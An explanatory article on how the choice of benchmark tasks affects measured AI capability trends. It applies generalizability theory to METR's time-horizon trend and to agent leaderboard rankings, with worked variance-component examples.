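# How Much of a Measured AI Capability Trend Is an Artefact of Task Sampling

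## Benchmarks as samples of tasks

An AI benchmark is a set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Agent benchmarks test whether a model can complete a piece of work, such as fixing a faulty program or training a classifier, without help. These tasks take effort to write and check, so an agent benchmark usually has between a few dozen and a few hundred. Readers nevertheless treat the results as evidence of much broader abilities, such as software engineering in general. Researchers also combine the scores of successive models into trends, which companies and governments use when judging how fast AI is advancing.

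A different set of tasks would have produced different scores, and might have changed the models' ranking or made the trend steeper or flatter. Psychologists have worked on this problem in human testing since the 1960s, and their method, generalizability theory, applies to AI benchmarks with few changes.

### From a single run to a trend

"Model" here means the underlying AI model, such as a given release of Claude or GPT. Evaluators place it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, keeps its state and turns its output into actions. The model and scaffold together form a system. The system attempts every task in a fixed collection, called the task suite, and a scoring program marks each attempt, or run, as a pass or a fail. A system may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task and record the share of runs that pass.

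The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how METR tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run it six independent times on each task in a larger test set, and human reviewers check any runs flagged as possible cheating before the results count.

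An average pass rate has no natural unit, and it loses its use at saturation, when the leading models solve nearly everything. METR therefore expresses a model's ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. The easiest tasks take seconds (which of four files is a shell script?), while one of the harder ones, speeding up a program that back-tests financial trades, takes about eight hours. For each system the researchers then fitted this curve:

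p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the system passes a task, and t is the task's length, normally the geometric mean of the times of the humans who succeeded at it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The fit gives h and β for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the system's time horizon, the human completion time for tasks it has a 50% chance of passing. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula does not include how long the AI works, and METR notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

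Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They also found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With logarithms to base 2, a β of 0.6 gives a fivefold gap. With these values, o3 would pass 80% of 22-minute tasks, 50% of 110-minute tasks and 23% of 440-minute tasks.

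The researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, which came out at 207 days, or about seven months. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. o3's horizon was 3,300 times as long, a little under twelve doublings in about six years. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out, so the exponential growth is an observed pattern, not one built into the method.

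METR has continued the series, but since May 2026 its page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also stated that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Splitting the spread in scores

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus error, and combines all sources of error into one term. In 1963, Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser proposed separating these sources by deliberately varying the conditions of a test and estimating how much each condition contributes to the spread in results. With H. Nanda, they expanded the proposal into a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

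*Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) explains the vocabulary with an invented example. Five soldiers load, unjam and unload a revolver while four observers time them, at two test stations and on two occasions. The soldiers are the object of measurement, which is what the score is meant to describe. Tasks, observers, stations and occasions are facets, meaning conditions that could have been different. A soldier's universe score is the average they would get over all the conditions the army wants to generalise to. The analysis divides the total variance in scores into variance components, one for each source of variation and each combination of sources.

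In Shavelson's figures, the variance component for tasks (20.0) is larger than the one for soldiers (14.1), largely because clearing a stoppage involves fewer steps than loading or unloading. But the soldier-by-task component is zero, because soldiers who were quick at one task were quick at the others. The component for observers' disagreement about particular soldiers is 8.75, enough for one observer to time soldier 1 as faster than soldier 4 and another to time them in the opposite order.

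For AI benchmarks, models take the soldiers' place. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats a 200-item coding benchmark as one draw from the space of all coding problems and writes the result of a single attempt, in slightly different symbols, as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d + g

The left side is the log-odds of success. Statisticians prefer this scale because log-odds can take any value, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so effects can be added together. The model's overall ability is a and the task's overall difficulty is d. The last term, g, is the model-by-task interaction, which is how much better or worse this model does on this task than a and d predict. For example, a model that has memorised the answer to one question has a large g only on that question.

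METR's curve has nearly the same form, with β log h for ability and β log t for difficulty. It has no g, and it makes the strong simplification that human time alone determines how hard a task is. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that it always passed around a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, GPT-5 would pass any task of roughly the length of its horizon about half the time. A different handful of two-hour tasks could therefore have given it a different score. One model's results cannot show whether the same tasks are hard for other models, and a small example shows why this matters.

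The table gives invented pass rates, in per cent, for three models on four tasks. To keep the arithmetic easy, the effects add in percentage points rather than on the log-odds scale.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No interaction** | | | | | |
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| Model C | 55 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
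| **With interaction** | | | | | |
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 65 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Model C | 55 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

In the upper half, a hard task is equally hard for every model. An evaluator who happened to use only Tasks 1 and 2 would report averages of 80, 70 and 45, while one who used only Tasks 3 and 4 would report 50, 40 and 15. Each model's average is 30 points lower on the second pair, but the order of the models and the gaps between them are the same.

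Each model and each task has the same average in the lower half as in the upper half, but A is unusually good at Task 3 and B is unusually bad at it. A leads by 85 to 55 on Tasks 1 and 3, but B leads by 55 to 45 on Tasks 2 and 4. Dropping only Task 3 also puts B ahead, by 63 to 60.

Variance components quantify the difference. In the lower half, each cell's residual is its score minus the value jointly predicted by its model's average and its task's average. The squared residuals sum to 1,200, and dividing by six degrees of freedom gives an interaction component of 200. The mean square for models is 1,300; subtracting 200 and dividing by four, the number of tasks, gives a model component of 275. The same calculation for tasks, dividing by the three models instead, gives 367. In the upper half, the interaction component is zero. In real data with a single run per cell, the 200 would also include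 random variation between runs, which only repeated runs can separate from the interaction.

Kwa and colleagues defend their trend by arguing that an easy sample of tasks raises every model's time horizon together, so they trust the slope of the line more than any single point on it. The strength of this defence depends on how much of the variation between tasks is common to all the models.

### When the tasks count as a sample

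If the claim is only that Model A passes more of these four tasks than Model B, the tasks are a fixed facet and there is no task-sampling error. The only remaining uncertainty is random variation between runs, and A's dependence on Task 3 is a fact about A. Shavelson allows conditions to be treated as fixed when nobody wants to generalise beyond those tested, or when those tested are the only ones that exist. The second case might apply if loading, unjamming and unloading were everything a soldier does with a revolver.

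If the claim is that A is better at tasks *like* these, the four tasks become a sample from a larger universe, and A's lead looks fragile. *New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a guide to evaluation statistics in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance over the broader universe of similar questions. NIST estimated both for 22 models. The uncertainty intervals were wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

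Statements about the pace of AI progress are nearly always about the wider universe of tasks that a benchmark samples from. Nguyen and Fithian make this explicit for the time horizon by treating METR's tasks as draws from a task distribution. They define a model's horizon as the task length at which the model has an average success rate of one half over all tasks of that length in the distribution. METR's usage is mixed. Its web page defines the horizon by tasks "in our suite", but Kwa and colleagues computed their error bars by resampling tasks, which makes sense only if other tasks could have been in the suite.

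Benchmark tasks are not drawn at random. No list of all software tasks exists from which to draw, and METR's tasks come in families of similar items, whose results tend to move together. Shavelson faced the same difficulty with the armed services, which had picked test tasks for being frequent, critical or feasible to observe. The usual answer is that an evaluator may treat tasks as a random sample if they are exchangeable, meaning that other tasks could have served equally well in their place. That is a judgement about how the suite was built, and it is hard to defend for some benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues mention HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept the questions that the best models of the day got wrong, so those questions are not interchangeable with ordinary ones.

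### Errors that more tasks will not cure

Task-sampling error is the difference between the result on the tasks used and the result on all tasks of the intended kind. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its measured horizons changed, which METR (2026) attributed mainly to the new mix of tasks and to noise between runs. Task-sampling error shrinks as a suite grows, but two other kinds of error that affect the same chart do not necessarily shrink with it.

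One problem is error in measuring task lengths. METR fits each model's curve against the time humans take to complete each task, typically estimated from about four attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings and were assigned an expert's estimate instead. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The trend seems less sensitive to this error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons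 themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The measured length of a task also depends on which humans are timed. On a small set of METR's internal programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Adding a thousand tasks timed with similar contractors would leave task lengths on the same scale.

The other source of error is bias from an unrepresentative suite. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained enough for a program to score. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times lower than for software, and gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Adding software tasks would tighten the error bars without changing that gap. Whether the gap counts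 as bias depends on the universe of tasks the claim refers to. Leaving out tasks like making coffee biases a forecast about work in general, but not one about software.

### The precedent in tests of people

People who test human performance learned how much the choice of tasks can matter long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American schools and armed services were trying out hands-on tests in place of multiple-choice papers, and the main worry was that examiners would disagree. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) brought together data from both settings. In the Marine Corps, two examiners scored 150 riflemen on 35 tasks, including establishing a helicopter landing zone and performing CPR. In the Navy, two examiners watched 26 machinist's mates carry out 11 engine-room tasks. Three other data sets covered school science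 and mathematics.

The examiners agreed well. Most of the error came from the person-by-task interaction, meaning that different people did well on different tasks. This interaction accounted for 55% of the total variance among the Marines, 60% in the Navy, and 48%, 49% and 82% in the three school studies. The tests would have needed between 8 tasks (in one of the school science studies) and 35 (for the Marines) to reach a generalizability coefficient of 0.80, which means that 80% of the variance in average scores reflects lasting differences between people.

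Some supporters of the new tests replied that the tasks were too different from one another. Shavelson and colleagues answered with six "mystery boxes", whose contents pupils had to work out using batteries, bulbs and wires. Pupils' results varied considerably from box to box even though the boxes posed the same kind of problem. Making tasks more alike would also make them less representative of the subject.

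A better objection is that when people attempt each task only once, a study can't distinguish someone who is bad at a task from someone who had a bad day with it. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up article, credits this point to Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel (1997). The 1993 report already contained evidence for it from 26 pupils who did two science tasks in May and again in October. The stable person-by-task interaction made up 32% of the variance, and a further 59% came from pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. Some of the variance that single-occasion studies attributed to tasks was therefore instability over time. AI evaluators can deal with this more easily than schools could, because they can run the same system on the same task many times.

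The percentages do not transfer to AI, because they depend on how much the people tested differ. Shavelson and colleagues traced part of the low reliability in the May and October data to a homogeneous group of pupils who nearly all scored well. Closely matched frontier models on a leaderboard are a similarly homogeneous group. A trend line from a two-second horizon to one of nearly two hours covers a far wider range of ability, so an interaction of the same size would disturb it much less.

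## What theory says about rankings and trend slopes

In generalizability theory, this comparison between the size of the interaction and the range of ability gives a formula for how reliable a ranking is. Similar algebra gives the error in the slope of a trend.

### Rankings and score levels

The result of one run breaks down as

X = μ + M + T + MT + e

Here μ is the average over all models and tasks, M is the model's advantage over the average model, and T is how easy the task is. MT is the model-by-task interaction, and e is random variation between runs. The variance components of M, T, MT and e are σ²_M, σ²_T, σ²_MT and σ²_e.

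A model's score is its average over n tasks. Averaging leaves σ²_M as it is and divides the other three components by n. If all the models attempt the same tasks, an easy selection raises every score by the same amount, so T has no effect on the ranking. The generalizability coefficient therefore leaves it out:

Eρ² = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n + σ²_e/n)

This version assumes one run per task. With R runs per task, the last term becomes σ²_e/(nR).

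Task difficulty does matter to someone who reads the score itself, for example to see whether a model has crossed a threshold that triggers extra safeguards. For this purpose the textbook chapter *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) gives a stricter measure, the dependability coefficient, which also counts difficulty as error:

Φ = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_T/n + σ²_MT/n + σ²_e/n)

The invented pass rates for Models A, B and C show how Eρ² and Φ differ. In the version with interaction, the components were 275 for models, 367 for tasks and 200 for combined interaction and run noise. With four tasks, Eρ² is 275/(275 + 50), or 0.85, while Φ is 275/(275 + 92 + 50), or 0.66. In the version without interaction, Eρ² is 1 but Φ is 0.75.

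If the models attempt different tasks, task difficulty no longer cancels out of the ranking. Each score then depends partly on the difficulty of that model's own tasks, so σ²_T/n counts as error for the ranking too.

The coefficient is as high as 0.85 in large part because Model C is far behind the others. The standard error of the gap between any two models is √(2 × 50), or 10 points, so A's 10-point lead over B is only one standard error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, warn that closely matched frontier models lower σ²_M, and with it the coefficient, however good the benchmark is.

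The coefficient also depends on the claim it is meant to support. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) describes a writing test with three essay prompts and two raters, where Eρ² is 0.74 and Φ is 0.68. If the examiner treats the prompts as fixed, the person-by-prompt component counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficients rise to 0.88 and 0.86 without any change to the test. For AI agents, a high coefficient calculated with fixed tasks does not support a claim about software engineering in general.

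Adding tasks brings diminishing returns in reliability. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on work-sample tests, gives the standard Spearman–Brown formula, under which a test k times as long, with comparable items, has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the original reliability. Brennan calculates that going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, but going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. He prefers the signal-to-noise ratio, Eρ²/(1 − Eρ²), which doubles when the number of items doubles. Both formulas assume that tasks are the only facet being sampled. Differences between scaffolds, for example, can keep reliability below 1 no matter how many tasks there are.

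### Telling interaction from luck

Suppose Model X and Model Y each pass 50 of 100 tasks. Model X always passes the same 50 and fails the others, while Model Y has an even chance on every task. With one run per task, both models produce the same mix of passes and fails, with a variance of 0.25 per result. But X's score varies only with the evaluator's choice of tasks, so repeating them would give the same score. Y's score varies only by chance from run to run, so repeating tasks would reduce the error as much as adding the same number of new ones.

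With one run per model on each task, an evaluator can estimate only the sum σ²_MT + σ²_e. That sum is enough to predict the reliability of another single-run evaluation, but not to decide whether to add more runs or more tasks.

Real systems fall between X and Y. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If it had an even chance of success on each of those, stable differences between tasks would account for two thirds of the variance and luck for the other third. Going from one run per task to six would cut the error variance of the average by 28%. Using the same number of runs on six times as many tasks, one run each, would cut it by 83%, although writing new tasks usually costs much more than repeating old ones.

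On the log-odds scale, a standard convention sets the noise variance at π²/3, or about 3.3. A logistic model is equivalent to a hidden continuous score that produces a pass whenever it exceeds zero, and π²/3 is the variance of the random part of that score. Hardy and colleagues had few repeated runs, so they use this figure for all the variance that their other components do not explain.

### Estimating the components

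Analysis of variance, which gave the components for Models A, B and C, is the oldest method and needs only arithmetic. The analyst computes a mean square for each source of variation, sets it equal to the value that theory predicts, and solves for the components. With n tasks and R runs:

σ²_M = (MS_M − MS_MT)/(nR)

σ²_MT = (MS_MT − MS_e)/R

MS_M, MS_MT and MS_e are the mean squares for models, interaction and runs. The subtractions are needed because random error makes models' estimated abilities differ even when their true abilities are identical. Stanford AIMS Lab warns against treating the uncorrected spread of estimated abilities as the true spread.

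Subtraction can also produce a negative estimate, which is impossible for a variance. Analysing A and B without C gives a model component of −50, because their averages are closer together than the interaction alone would normally make them. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), a program for analysing AI test results, replaces negative estimates with zero. It also does not run if any model has skipped a task, and agent leaderboards have many missing results.

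Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) can be used when some results are missing. It finds the variance components that make the observed results most probable, with a correction for having estimated the averages from the same data. In its usual form, it treats passes and fails as ordinary numbers with a constant error variance. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a pass, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. When Hardy and colleagues compared methods on the pooled results of nine agent benchmarks, REML attributed 46% of the variance to the unexplained residual, while a logistic model attributed 24%. They conclude that REML in its linear form overstates noise and understates the effects of identifiable sources such as tasks and models.

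When data are thin, ordinary logistic fits can estimate small variance components as zero. In Hardy and colleagues' comparison, they put the model-by-task component at zero on five of the nine benchmarks, while a Bayesian logistic fit put it at between 2% and 12% of the variance on those five. The Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over plausible component sizes and returns a range of values instead of a single best guess. The average of that range is always above zero, so the higher figures do not prove that an interaction exists. They do show that the zeros are weak evidence against one. For sparse pass-or-fail data, the Bayesian logistic model is the best of these options, as long as readers look at the whole range.

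None of the methods can make up for having too few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used analysis of variance on five models, each tested with four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks, and estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Under the usual normal assumptions, a variance estimated from five models has a standard error about 70% as large as the variance itself, even if each model's average is known exactly.

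### From a ranking to a slope

A ranking ignores release dates, but a trend depends on them. Standard regression algebra extends the decomposition. Let y be a model's result on a task, on the log-odds scale:

y = μ + b·d_m + u_m + v_t + c_t·d_m + e_mt

The release date d_m is measured in years from the average date, so the dates sum to zero. The slope b is the average yearly gain, and u_m is how far model m lies above or below the trend line. Task t has easiness v_t, and c_t is how much faster or slower models are improving on it than on the average task. The last term, e_mt, combines the rest of the model-task interaction with run noise.

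If every model attempts the same n tasks, and S is the sum of the squared dates, the fitted slope is

b̂ = b + c̄ + Σd_m(u_m + ē_m)/S

A bar means an average over the tasks. Easiness has disappeared, because v̄ is the same for every model and the dates sum to zero. If the remaining terms are independent, the variance of the slope is

Var(b̂) = σ²_c/n + (σ²_u + σ²_e/n)/S

Testing more models increases S and shrinks everything in the bracket, but it does not change σ²_c/n. With a thousand models, we could estimate precisely how fast AI is improving on these n tasks, but we would be just as unsure whether it is improving at the same rate on other tasks.

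An example with assumed values shows the rough sizes involved. METR's doubling time of 207 days is 1.76 doublings a year. With β at 0.6, each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds of passing a given task, so b is about 1.06 a year. Let σ_c be 0.8, σ_u be 0.4 and σ_e be 2.

The value for σ_e has some empirical support. Hardy and colleagues' pooled estimate of the model-by-task standard deviation is 0.88, and combining it with logistic noise gives √(0.77 + 3.29), or 2.0. With the value for σ_u, a typical model's time horizon is above or below the trend by a factor of 1.6. The value for σ_c is probably too high, since it implies that newer models do worse than older ones on about one task in eleven.

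Ten models spaced evenly over two years give an S of about 4.07. The table shows the slope variance in thousandths for this case and three others.

| Models | Years | Tasks | Tasks mastered at different rates (σ²_c/n) | Models off the trend (σ²_u/S) | Residual (σ²_e/nS) | Total | Share that more tasks could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 13 | 39 | 20 | 72 | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 6 | 39 | 10 | 55 | 29% |
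| 40 | 2 | 50 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 30 | 62% |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 19 | 77% |

With ten models, two years and 50 tasks, the standard error is 0.27, a quarter of the slope. A measured doubling time of 207 days would have a 95% interval from about 140 to 410 days. Unlimited tasks would narrow this only to about 150 to 330 days, because most of the variance comes from the scatter of just ten models around the trend line. Halving σ_c to 0.4 lowers the share of the variance that more tasks could remove from 45% to 37%.

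With 40 models, or with ten spread over six years, the total variance is much smaller, and most of it comes from the choice of tasks. The task sample therefore matters more for an estimate of the long-run doubling time than for a claim that progress has sped up over the past two years, where most of the uncertainty comes from having few models.

A reliable ranking does not guarantee a precise slope. In the first row of the table, the generalizability coefficient for ranking all ten models is about 0.88, largely because later models are better. It would be about 0.67 for models released on the same date. The slope is uncertain by a quarter, which neither coefficient reflects.

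### When errors in level cancel

Kwa and colleagues defend their trend by arguing that an easy sample of tasks raises all the horizons together. This corresponds to the disappearance of v̄. If the sample multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without tilting. An error in human timings that stretches every task length by the same factor has the same effect. A factor of 2.3 would not change the doubling time, but it would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by about eight months.

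A timing error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend. Suppose the timings are right for one-minute tasks but twice too long for 17-hour tasks, with the error rising steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. Going from one minute to 17 hours takes ten doublings, but the mistaken timings would make it eleven. A true doubling time of 228 days would then appear as 207 days.

The cancellation also fails if older and newer models attempt different tasks, which can happen when an evaluator replaces a saturated suite. Suppose the five older models in the example attempt 50 tasks and the five newer ones attempt 50 others. Any difference in difficulty between the suites would then look like progress or hide it. If task difficulty has a standard deviation of 2.41, Hardy and colleagues' pooled value, the standard error of the slope rises from 0.27 to 0.42, even though there are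 twice as many tasks. If all ten models attempted all 100 tasks, it would be 0.24. The error in a time-horizon trend would be smaller, because human completion times account for part of the difference in difficulty. Running some models on both suites would also let the evaluator estimate the difference and subtract it.

Testing all models on the same suite does not entirely solve the problem. In a logistic fit, a task's influence on a model's estimated horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), so tasks that the model passes about half the time count most. For a model like o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes and β still at 0.6, a two-second task (GPT-2's horizon) has 0.4% of the influence of a 110-minute task. The two models' estimated horizons therefore depend on almost entirely different tasks. If the hour-long tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy, the fit overestimates o3's horizon but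 not GPT-2's, which makes the trend line too steep.

The overlap is much greater over shorter periods. Two years at METR's pace is 3.5 doublings, and tasks at the older model's horizon still have 38% of the maximum influence on the newer model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for recent stretches of the trend than for the full six years, and the six-year row of the table is too optimistic.

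### Related tasks count for less

The formulas so far treat each task as an independent draw, but a second task from the same family adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect:

1 + (k − 1)r

Here k is the number of tasks in each family and r is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

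METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, or about 2.9 per family. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1.94 and the suite is equivalent to about 117 independent tasks. That number would be 228 if r were 0 and 79 if r were 1.

Uneven family sizes further reduce the effective number of independent tasks, because large families dominate the average. If 40 of the families had one task each and the other 39 shared the remaining 188 equally, the suite would be worth about 89 independent tasks at the same r.

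Which correlation between related tasks matters depends on what is being estimated. For a score level, it is the correlation between the tasks' difficulties. For a ranking, it is how consistently a model that does unexpectedly well on one of the tasks also does so on the others. For the σ²_c/n term in a slope, it is how similar the rates are at which models are mastering the tasks. The same suite can therefore have different effective sizes for score levels, rankings and slopes.

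### Lost information at the frontier

The coefficient Eρ² is an average over all the models, and it can hide poor precision at the top. Stanford AIMS Lab measures the precision for a particular model by its test information, the sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks:

I = Σp(1 − p)

The standard error of the model's ability, on the log-odds scale, is 1/√I. The conditional reliability at that level of ability is 1 − 1/(I·σ²_M). The table gives both for 100 equally difficult tasks, with σ²_M = 1 and, again, β = 0.6. The standard errors include only run noise, with one run per task.

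| Chance of passing each task | Information | Standard error (log-odds) | As a factor in time horizon | Conditional reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 3.2 | 0 |

A suite that ranks last year's models well can therefore be useless for ranking this year's. Real suites contain tasks of varying difficulty, so they lose information gradually as models improve, and what remains comes from the hardest tasks. If a new model is almost certain to pass 90 of 100 tasks and has an even chance on each of the other ten, nearly all the information about its ability comes from those ten, and its measured horizon has roughly the task-sampling error of a ten-task suite. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to models in this position, since its suite has few tasks in that range.

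Saturation is especially harmful to trend estimates because it affects the newest models, which sit at the end of the line and have the most leverage on its slope. In the example with ten models and 50 tasks, raising the newest model's pass rate from around 50% to 95% adds enough noise to increase the variance of the slope by 29%, even if the other nine models are measured as precisely as before.

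It also bends any trend in raw pass rates. A model family that starts at 50% and gains 1.06 in log-odds each year reaches 74%, then 89%, then 96%. The yearly gains shrink from 24 points to 15 and then 7, although the underlying rate of progress is constant. The log-odds scale removes this bend, but it cannot determine the ability of a model that passes every task. Any sufficiently high ability fits those results equally well, so the estimate depends on the prior or upper limit the analyst chooses.

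## Variance decompositions of agent leaderboards

In 2026 several groups estimated these variance components from real agent results. The choice of model accounts for about 3% of the variance in one study and 45% in another, but these percentages are not directly comparable because they have different denominators and the studies compared very different sets of models.

### How a 3% share can still rank agents

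When Hardy and colleagues pooled the results of nine agent benchmarks, differences in the models' overall ability made up only about 3% of the variance, and the model-by-task interaction about 4%.

A share that small sounds like a verdict on the benchmarks, but it describes single results, and nobody ranks agents on one result. As an invented example, suppose agents account for 3% of the variance, the interaction for a much larger 15% and the residual for 40%. The remaining 42% is task difficulty, which does not affect the ranking if all the agents attempt the same tasks. With n tasks,

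Eρ² = 3/(3 + (15 + 40)/n)

For score levels, task difficulty counts as error too, so the 55 becomes 97.

| Tasks | Reliability of the ranking | Reliability of the score level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Results on one task give almost no information about which agent is better, while results on a hundred rank the agents fairly dependably. However, the 3% share is uncertain, because an analyst with a dozen agents can't easily tell it from 1%. If the true share were 1%, with the same interaction and residual variance, 100 tasks would give a reliability of only 0.65.

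Rankings can also stay stable when tasks vary widely. *NetConfArena* (2026), a test of agents that configure computer networks, generates several instances from each task template. Differences between instances accounted for 33.0% to 85.7% of the variance in scores, with a median of 56.7%. The order of eight agent settings still looked stable across task subcategories. This is mild evidence, because the settings included both the small qwen3-8B and the much stronger deepseek-v4-pro, which almost any set of tasks would separate.

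### Ranking systems and ranking models

The nine benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a Princeton group set up to run many agents under standard conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that HAL launched with 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Hardy and colleagues analysed a later version with 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

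The data have large gaps. Only nine models appear on every benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark.

For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian logistic model with separate terms for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. The scaffold adds a term to the reliability formula. Let σ²_MA be the model-by-scaffold component, which measures how far some models benefit from a particular scaffold more than others do, and let q be the number of scaffolds in which each model is tried. Then

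Eρ² = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n + σ²_MA/q + σ²_e/(nq))

A leaderboard can rank models or systems, where a system is a model together with its scaffold. When evaluators rank systems, the scaffold's own effect and its fit with the model both count as signal, because the scaffold is part of what they want to rank. Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of system rankings at 0.935 to 0.994 and that of model rankings at 0.148 to 0.841.

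The next table lists these figures with the variance components used to calculate them. The shares are percentages of the variance in single runs on the log-odds scale. The last column, calculated from the same components, gives the reliability of ranking models that all use one given scaffold, without generalising to other scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model share | Model-by-task share | Model-by-scaffold share | Reliability, systems | Reliability, models | Reliability, models in one given scaffold |
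|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.91 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.95 |
| GAIA | 165 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.98 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.97 |
| SciCode | 65 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.97 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.93 |
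| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 14.2 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.99 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.87 |
| USACO | 307 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 0.994 | 0.375 | over 0.99 |

GAIA, a set of questions that call for web browsing and file reading, shows why the columns differ so much. Its model-by-task share is 10.2%, which falls to 0.06% when divided by the 165 tasks. Its model-by-scaffold share is 7.9%, and adding tasks does not reduce it. The reported reliabilities match a design with one scaffold per model (q = 1). Under that design, GAIA's shares give a reliability of 0.34, close to the reported 0.318. With two scaffolds per model, they would give 0.51.

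So the low reliabilities for models mostly reflect the choice of scaffold. With the scaffold held fixed, the choice of tasks changes the ranking of a whole pool much less, and no value in the last column is below 0.87. Adding more tasks of the same kind would therefore do little to make model rankings on HAL more reliable.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated inter-scaffold reliability, which is how well the ranking of models in one scaffold predicts their ranking in another on the same tasks. It ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out requests on live websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce results from scientific papers. These values are close to the reliabilities for models because both formulas reduce to σ²_M/(σ²_M + σ²_MA) when there are many tasks.

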